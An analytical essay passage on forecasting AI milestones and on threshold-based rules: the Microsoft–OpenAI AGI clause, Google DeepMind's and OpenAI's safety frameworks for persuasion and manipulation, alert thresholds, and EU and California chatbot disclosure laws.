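The disadvantage is that nobody knows which tasks will make up the missing 10%. The O\*NET database that the MIT survey used lists 18,786 tasks, so machines could pass the threshold and still fail at almost 1,900 of them. Those could include most of the songwriting, negotiating and counselling. Asking about creative and social tasks separately would be more useful for this kind of work.

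### Splitting one forecast into several

Some forecasts combine even more achievements. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts about a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert gave this a 23% chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the question had actually asked what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that this scenario best matched reality. The 23% was therefore a forecast of other experts' opinions, and the institute later corrected its wording. Even if 23% were the probability of the whole scenario, it would not show how likely the novel was on its own.

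A better forecast would put a date and a probability on each step. Suppose somebody wants to predict an AI bestseller and chooses three milestones, with invented probabilities:

1. By the end of 2027, blind readers of whole books prefer AI novels to published first novels at least half the time. The forecaster gives this 60%.
2. By the end of 2029, an AI novel by an unknown name sells 10,000 copies without advertising. The forecaster gives this 50% if AI has met the first milestone and 10% if it hasn't.
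3. By the end of 2032, an AI novel makes the New York Times list without a famous name or bulk purchases. The forecaster gives this 60% if AI has met the second milestone and 15% if it hasn't.

The overall probabilities of the second and third milestones follow from these numbers:

$$P(\text{second}) = 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.34$$

$$P(\text{third}) = 0.34 \times 0.6 + 0.66 \times 0.15 \approx 0.30$$

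As results come in, the later probabilities change.

| What has happened | Chance of 10,000 sales | Chance of a bestseller |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 34% | 30% |
| Readers prefer AI novels at least half the time | 50% | 38% |
| Readers prefer them less than half the time | 10% | 20% |
| An AI novel sells 10,000 copies | – | 60% |
| No AI novel sells 10,000 copies | – | 15% |

The forecaster learns something in 2027 instead of waiting until 2032. If AI novels do well with blind readers but then don't sell, the obstacle is probably the market rather than the writing. The forecaster should record the 2027 result as a win rate, because 48% and 5% both miss the first milestone but imply very different chances of reaching the next two. The example assumes that the blind test affects the chance of a bestseller only through sales, but a 90% win rate would probably raise that chance even if sales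 were slow.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters were about right on AI's benchmark scores in 2025, and that their median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected such AI by 2030 predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. Some of the people who expected it later also expected benchmark scores to rise quickly, but thought the scores were weaker evidence of human-level AI. The high scores in 2025 therefore did little to show which group was right about the date.

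In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one recent set of the test's problems. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the experts' later dates for programming were clearly too cautious and should change a lot. Their dates for novels should change less, because a novel's success depends on readers liking it and can't be checked automatically, as a program can.

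## Rules and contracts that depend on a threshold

A vague milestone does more harm in a contract or law than in a survey, because a contract or law may require someone to pay money or stop work when AI reaches it. For years, Microsoft and OpenAI had a contract whose terms changed if AI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), but in April 2026 they replaced at least part of that condition with a calendar date. AI companies' safety rules set thresholds for narrower skills, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI disagree about whether persuasion needs one. Laws that require chatbots to identify themselves mostly apply regardless of how skilled the chatbot is.

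### What changed hands at AGI

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the condition to 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". Under that condition, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify which humans or which work to use for the comparison, or who decides whether it has been met.

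The companies later defined the threshold by profit. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it also depends on prices and competitors, so a price war could have delayed OpenAI from meeting this definition by several years.

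TechRadar explains that until October 2025, OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, even though it stood to gain from doing so. That month, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that required an independent panel of experts to verify the claim. The new terms also reduced what Microsoft would lose from such a declaration. The table compares them with the terms OpenAI (2026) published the following April in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*.

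| | October 2025 terms, once the panel verified AGI | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Continue to 2032, but no longer exclusive | Continue to 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | End (or end in 2030, if that came first) | Not in the announcement |
| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue | End, though OpenAI could spread what it owed over a longer period | Continue to 2030, up to a total cap |
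| Where OpenAI can sell access to its models | No longer only through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure | Any cloud provider |

Under the 2025 terms, the date on which the panel verified AGI would still have greatly affected how much OpenAI paid Microsoft. If the payments came to $8 billion a year, for example, verification a year earlier would have cost Microsoft about $8 billion, even if OpenAI's models had barely changed during that year. OpenAI would have had a strong reason to argue for the earlier date and Microsoft for the later one.

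In a joint statement in February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. Two months later they agreed that the payments would run to 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The April announcement doesn't use the term AGI, but Willison and The Verge both took this phrase to mean that the clause no longer applies.

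Microsoft lost its exclusive rights immediately, but it no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue or risks losing OpenAI's payments because of a panel's verdict. OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider and has a cap on what it owes, but it can't end the payments early by declaring AGI.

The companies had other reasons to renegotiate, so the change is only modest evidence that AGI is a bad contract trigger. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) notes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also had doubts about the term. According to The Decoder, he called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before announcing a contract that depended on it.

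### Is AGI a milestone?

In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that no level of AI ability will by itself bring sudden economic change or danger. Everyone could see that the atomic bomb worked when it exploded, but they expect no such moment for AGI. Companies would still have to build products around it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators, which they think will take decades.

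A definition of AGI based on tests is fairly easy to check, but a system could pass the tests without having much effect on the world. A definition based on effects, such as the OpenAI charter's standard of outperforming people at most economically valuable work, guarantees that AGI matters, but people can confirm that a system meets it only long after the important decisions have been made.

The best reply to the argument that adoption is slow is that some effects don't need decades of adoption. For AI to speed up AI research, only the few companies that build it have to use it, and they are unusually quick to adopt their own products. If each improvement then sped up the next, as in the chain-reaction comparison, this could happen before the rest of the economy had widely adopted AI. A political campaign could also use a manipulative chatbot without waiting for slower organisations to adopt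 AI.

A threshold can also be useful when nothing changes abruptly at it. A voting age of 18 works because anyone can check a date of birth, even though people don't become wiser on their eighteenth birthday. On this view, AGI is a poor trigger for a rule or contract because people can't agree on whether a system has reached it, not because progress is smooth.

Kapoor and Narayanan seem right about the contract and about jobs, which are unlikely to vanish in the week a company announces AGI. Their argument is weaker against thresholds for a single dangerous ability, but confirmation that a model has crossed one can still come late. For example, one level in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies once developers have used a model to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, when the acceleration the rule is supposed to prepare for has already begun.

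### Does persuasion need a safety level?

Google's Frontier Safety Framework is the company's set of rules for severe risks from its most advanced models. It is built around "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. In September 2025, Flynn, King and Dragan announced a level for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. They said it put the company's research on manipulation into practice.

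In the April 2026 version, a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in its interactions with people. The changes must also be likely to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

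The company runs "early-warning evaluations" to find out how close a model is to the critical level. It also sets an "alert threshold" a little below that level, in case a model reaches the critical level before the next full assessment. According to Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ConductAtlas quotes, the model has already reached the alert threshold in another domain, cyberattacks, but not the critical level.

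If a Google model reached the critical level for manipulation, the company could keep developing it and using it internally without waiting for the safeguards required for release. Before releasing it outside the company, Google would have to conclude that its safeguards had made the remaining risk acceptable, and support that conclusion with a written argument called a safety case. Google can consider whether competitors already offer similar models with weaker safeguards.

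Manipulation is harder to test than persuasion. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) distinguishes giving someone facts for a health decision from frightening them into a harmful one. An opinion scale could record the same shift in both cases. Google's researchers therefore told models to manipulate people, and measured how often the models used manipulative tactics and whether the tactics worked. More than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India took part in the nine studies, making decisions such as simulated investments or choices between dietary supplements.

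The models were least effective on health, and success in one domain didn't predict success in another. A rule that sets a single threshold for manipulation therefore needs a separate test for each high-stakes setting. A model could be harmless as an investment adviser but dangerous in an election, and averaging the two results would hide the danger.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had four levels for persuasion. A "medium" model was about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a news article, and a "high" one matched a large political campaign team. Under the framework, OpenAI could not release a model still rated "high" after safeguards. In April 2025, the company removed persuasion from the framework and kept three tracked categories: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

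The April 2025 framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either too fast to respond to or impossible to undo. "Severe" means something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit these criteria and that many of the problems it causes needed society-wide solutions. The company would instead rely on its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

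The companies disagree less about the facts than their decisions suggest. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind thinks that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. For that reason it doesn't require very expensive security for the model, but it still keeps the level. One argument for keeping it is that society can't start defending itself until somebody notices the problem. OpenAI's choice also has an argument behind it, since a framework for catastrophes may work better if it covers nothing else.

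OpenAI chose an unfortunate time to remove from its framework the persuasion level at which it had to hold back a model. By late 2025, AI was beating professional canvassers and elite debaters at shifting opinions in text conversations. That doesn't make it as effective as a campaign team, which also has to get voters to listen, but under the old "high" level OpenAI would have had to explain the difference. OpenAI still has to examine the risk in Europe, because it has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers must assess.

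### A trigger that gives no warning

Google's alert thresholds are meant to solve a problem that the freelance projects illustrate. Suppose a law requires a government to offer retraining to designers once the best AI agent's automation rate reaches 10%. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had a rate of 8.3%, which would not have triggered the requirement, but Claude Fable 5, in the same set of results, had a rate of 15.8%. The government would have gone from having no duty to being well past the threshold without warning.

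Opus 4.8's measured rate was 8.3%, but its true rate might already have been above the threshold. The test had only 240 projects, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 5.5% to 12.5%.

A safety margin means starting to prepare at a lower rate. How much lower depends on how fast AI improves, how often people test it and how long the preparations take. On the chess rating scale, a 10% automation rate is a gap of −382 points. If agents gain $g$ points a month, tests are $m$ months apart and preparations take $p$ months, the alert line should be at

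$$a = -382 - g(m+p)$$

The $m$ is there because an agent could cross the threshold the day after a test, and nobody would notice until the next one. The table uses the leading agent's average gain of 43 points a month up to July 2026 and assumes that preparations take three months.

| Time between tests | Safety margin | Alert line as an automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 172 points | 4.0% |
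| Four months | 301 points | 1.9% |
| Six months | 387 points | 1.2% |

With monthly tests, an alert line of 4% would have been reasonable. Claude Opus 4.6 crossed it in February 2026 with a score of 4.2%, five months before the 15.8% result. With tests every four months, the line would have had to be below 2%, and the alert would have triggered on the first day because the best agent had already scored 2.5% when the index launched. More frequent testing allows a smaller safety margin, so the alert line can be set higher.

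These margins depend on a rate of progress that nobody knew in advance. From July to November the leader gained about 57 points a month. At that speed, an agent would go from 4% to 10% in three months. Waiting up to a month for the next test could then leave only two months for preparation that takes three. Google's framework covers this case by allowing the company to test more often or move the alert threshold if progress speeds up.

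A lower line also produces more false alarms. An agent whose true rate is 2.5% has about an 8% chance of scoring 4% or more on 240 projects by luck. If six such agents took the test and their results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 39%. Requiring a second test on new projects would cut each agent's chance of a false alarm to under 1%. But it would take more time, and it would miss an agent whose true rate was exactly 4% about three times in four.

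How much false alarms matter depends mostly on what people have to do in response. Suppose the government would spend $1 million to prepare the retraining and lose $20 million if the retraining were needed but not ready. Preparing is then worthwhile if an alarm has more than a 5% chance of being right, so the government should tolerate up to 19 false alarms for every real one. If the alarm instead blocked a product at a cost of $15 million, it would have to be right at least 75% of the time. It therefore makes sense to attach cheap duties, such as extra tests and a written plan, to the alert line and expensive ones to the trigger.

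Too many false alarms can also lead people to ignore the next one. Google DeepMind may raise an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This is a sensible way to deal with false alarms, but the company could also use it to dismiss a valid alert that is inconvenient. In the post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, welcomes the framework's earlier warnings for some other risks, but criticises its limited outside accountability and notes that it doesn't specify who can block a release.

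### Telling people that it's a machine

Disclosure laws avoid most of this problem because they apply to chatbots regardless of quality. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, companies must design AI systems that interact directly with people to make clear that they are AI. Companies whose systems generate text, images, sound or video must also mark the output in a way that software can detect. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, gave companies until December 2, 2026 to add these marks to the output of systems already on the market.

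Organisations that publish deepfakes have to label them. If a deepfake is part of an obviously artistic or fictional work, a discreet notice that doesn't spoil the work is enough. AI text that informs the public about matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties don't cover private, non-professional use, such as a bridesmaid reading out a toast written by ChatGPT.

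California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must clearly state that it is AI. If the operator knows a user is a child, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and suggest a break.

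Both laws still depend partly on whether people could mistake a chatbot for a human. The EU doesn't require a chatbot to identify itself if a reasonably attentive person would find it obvious that it is an AI, and California requires its general notice only if people would otherwise be misled. A chatbot that is obviously an AI could therefore be exempt until it improved. But the threshold matters little in practice because a notice costs almost nothing, so a company that isn't sure whether its chatbot could pass for human can add one anyway.

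Disclosure doesn't limit what AI can do to people who know they are dealing with AI. For example, labeling political messages as AI-generated doesn't seem to make them less persuasive. A notice protects someone who wants to talk to a person, but it is a poor substitute for Google's manipulation tests. Disclosure duties and rules based on skill levels address different harms, so a government may well want both.

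### Steps for jobs, stops for irreversible harm

Mertens and colleagues argue that gradual progress gives workers and governments several years to adjust. This favours regular measurement, with duties that grow as AI improves. A government could publish automation rates every quarter and fund some retraining at 10%, more at 20% and a full programme at 40%. These steps are still triggers, but a two-point measurement error would affect only part of the budget. With a single trigger at 10%, the same error could decide whether the whole programme was funded.

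Stepped duties also give companies less reason to manipulate the result. OpenAI and Microsoft could have fought over a verdict worth billions of dollars, but few companies would sue over a slightly larger training grant. The disadvantage is that people can get used to each small step and never ask whether they want to reach the last one.

Several years is also a short time for a legislature. The AI Act became law in August 2024, but its Article 50 did not apply until two years later. In little more than half that time, the best agent's automation rate on freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. Even if ability rises smoothly, a government that waits for clear evidence before drafting a law could act too late for that kind of work. It would do better to pass the law early and tie the start of each duty to measured AI ability.

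If a threshold is real, or the harm can't be undone, measurement and gradual adjustment aren't enough. Developers would need safeguards in place before the next model and a firm rule about when to stop. Google's first framework, from 2024, listed pausing deployment or development as one response if safeguards weren't ready. In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something stronger. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards required before each step up.

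For design, writing and most other creative work, the case for stepped duties is stronger. Losing clients harms a designer, but a government can notice the harm and pay for retraining or income support. Election manipulation is harder to remedy, since a campaign could start using a new model within days and the vote can't easily be rerun. A firm limit on releasing a model capable of such manipulation would be reasonable, provided the company starts testing well before its models reach that limit. Altman and Brockman's broader limits would first need an agreed way to measure how intelligent a system is, and OpenAI and Microsoft never published one for AGI.
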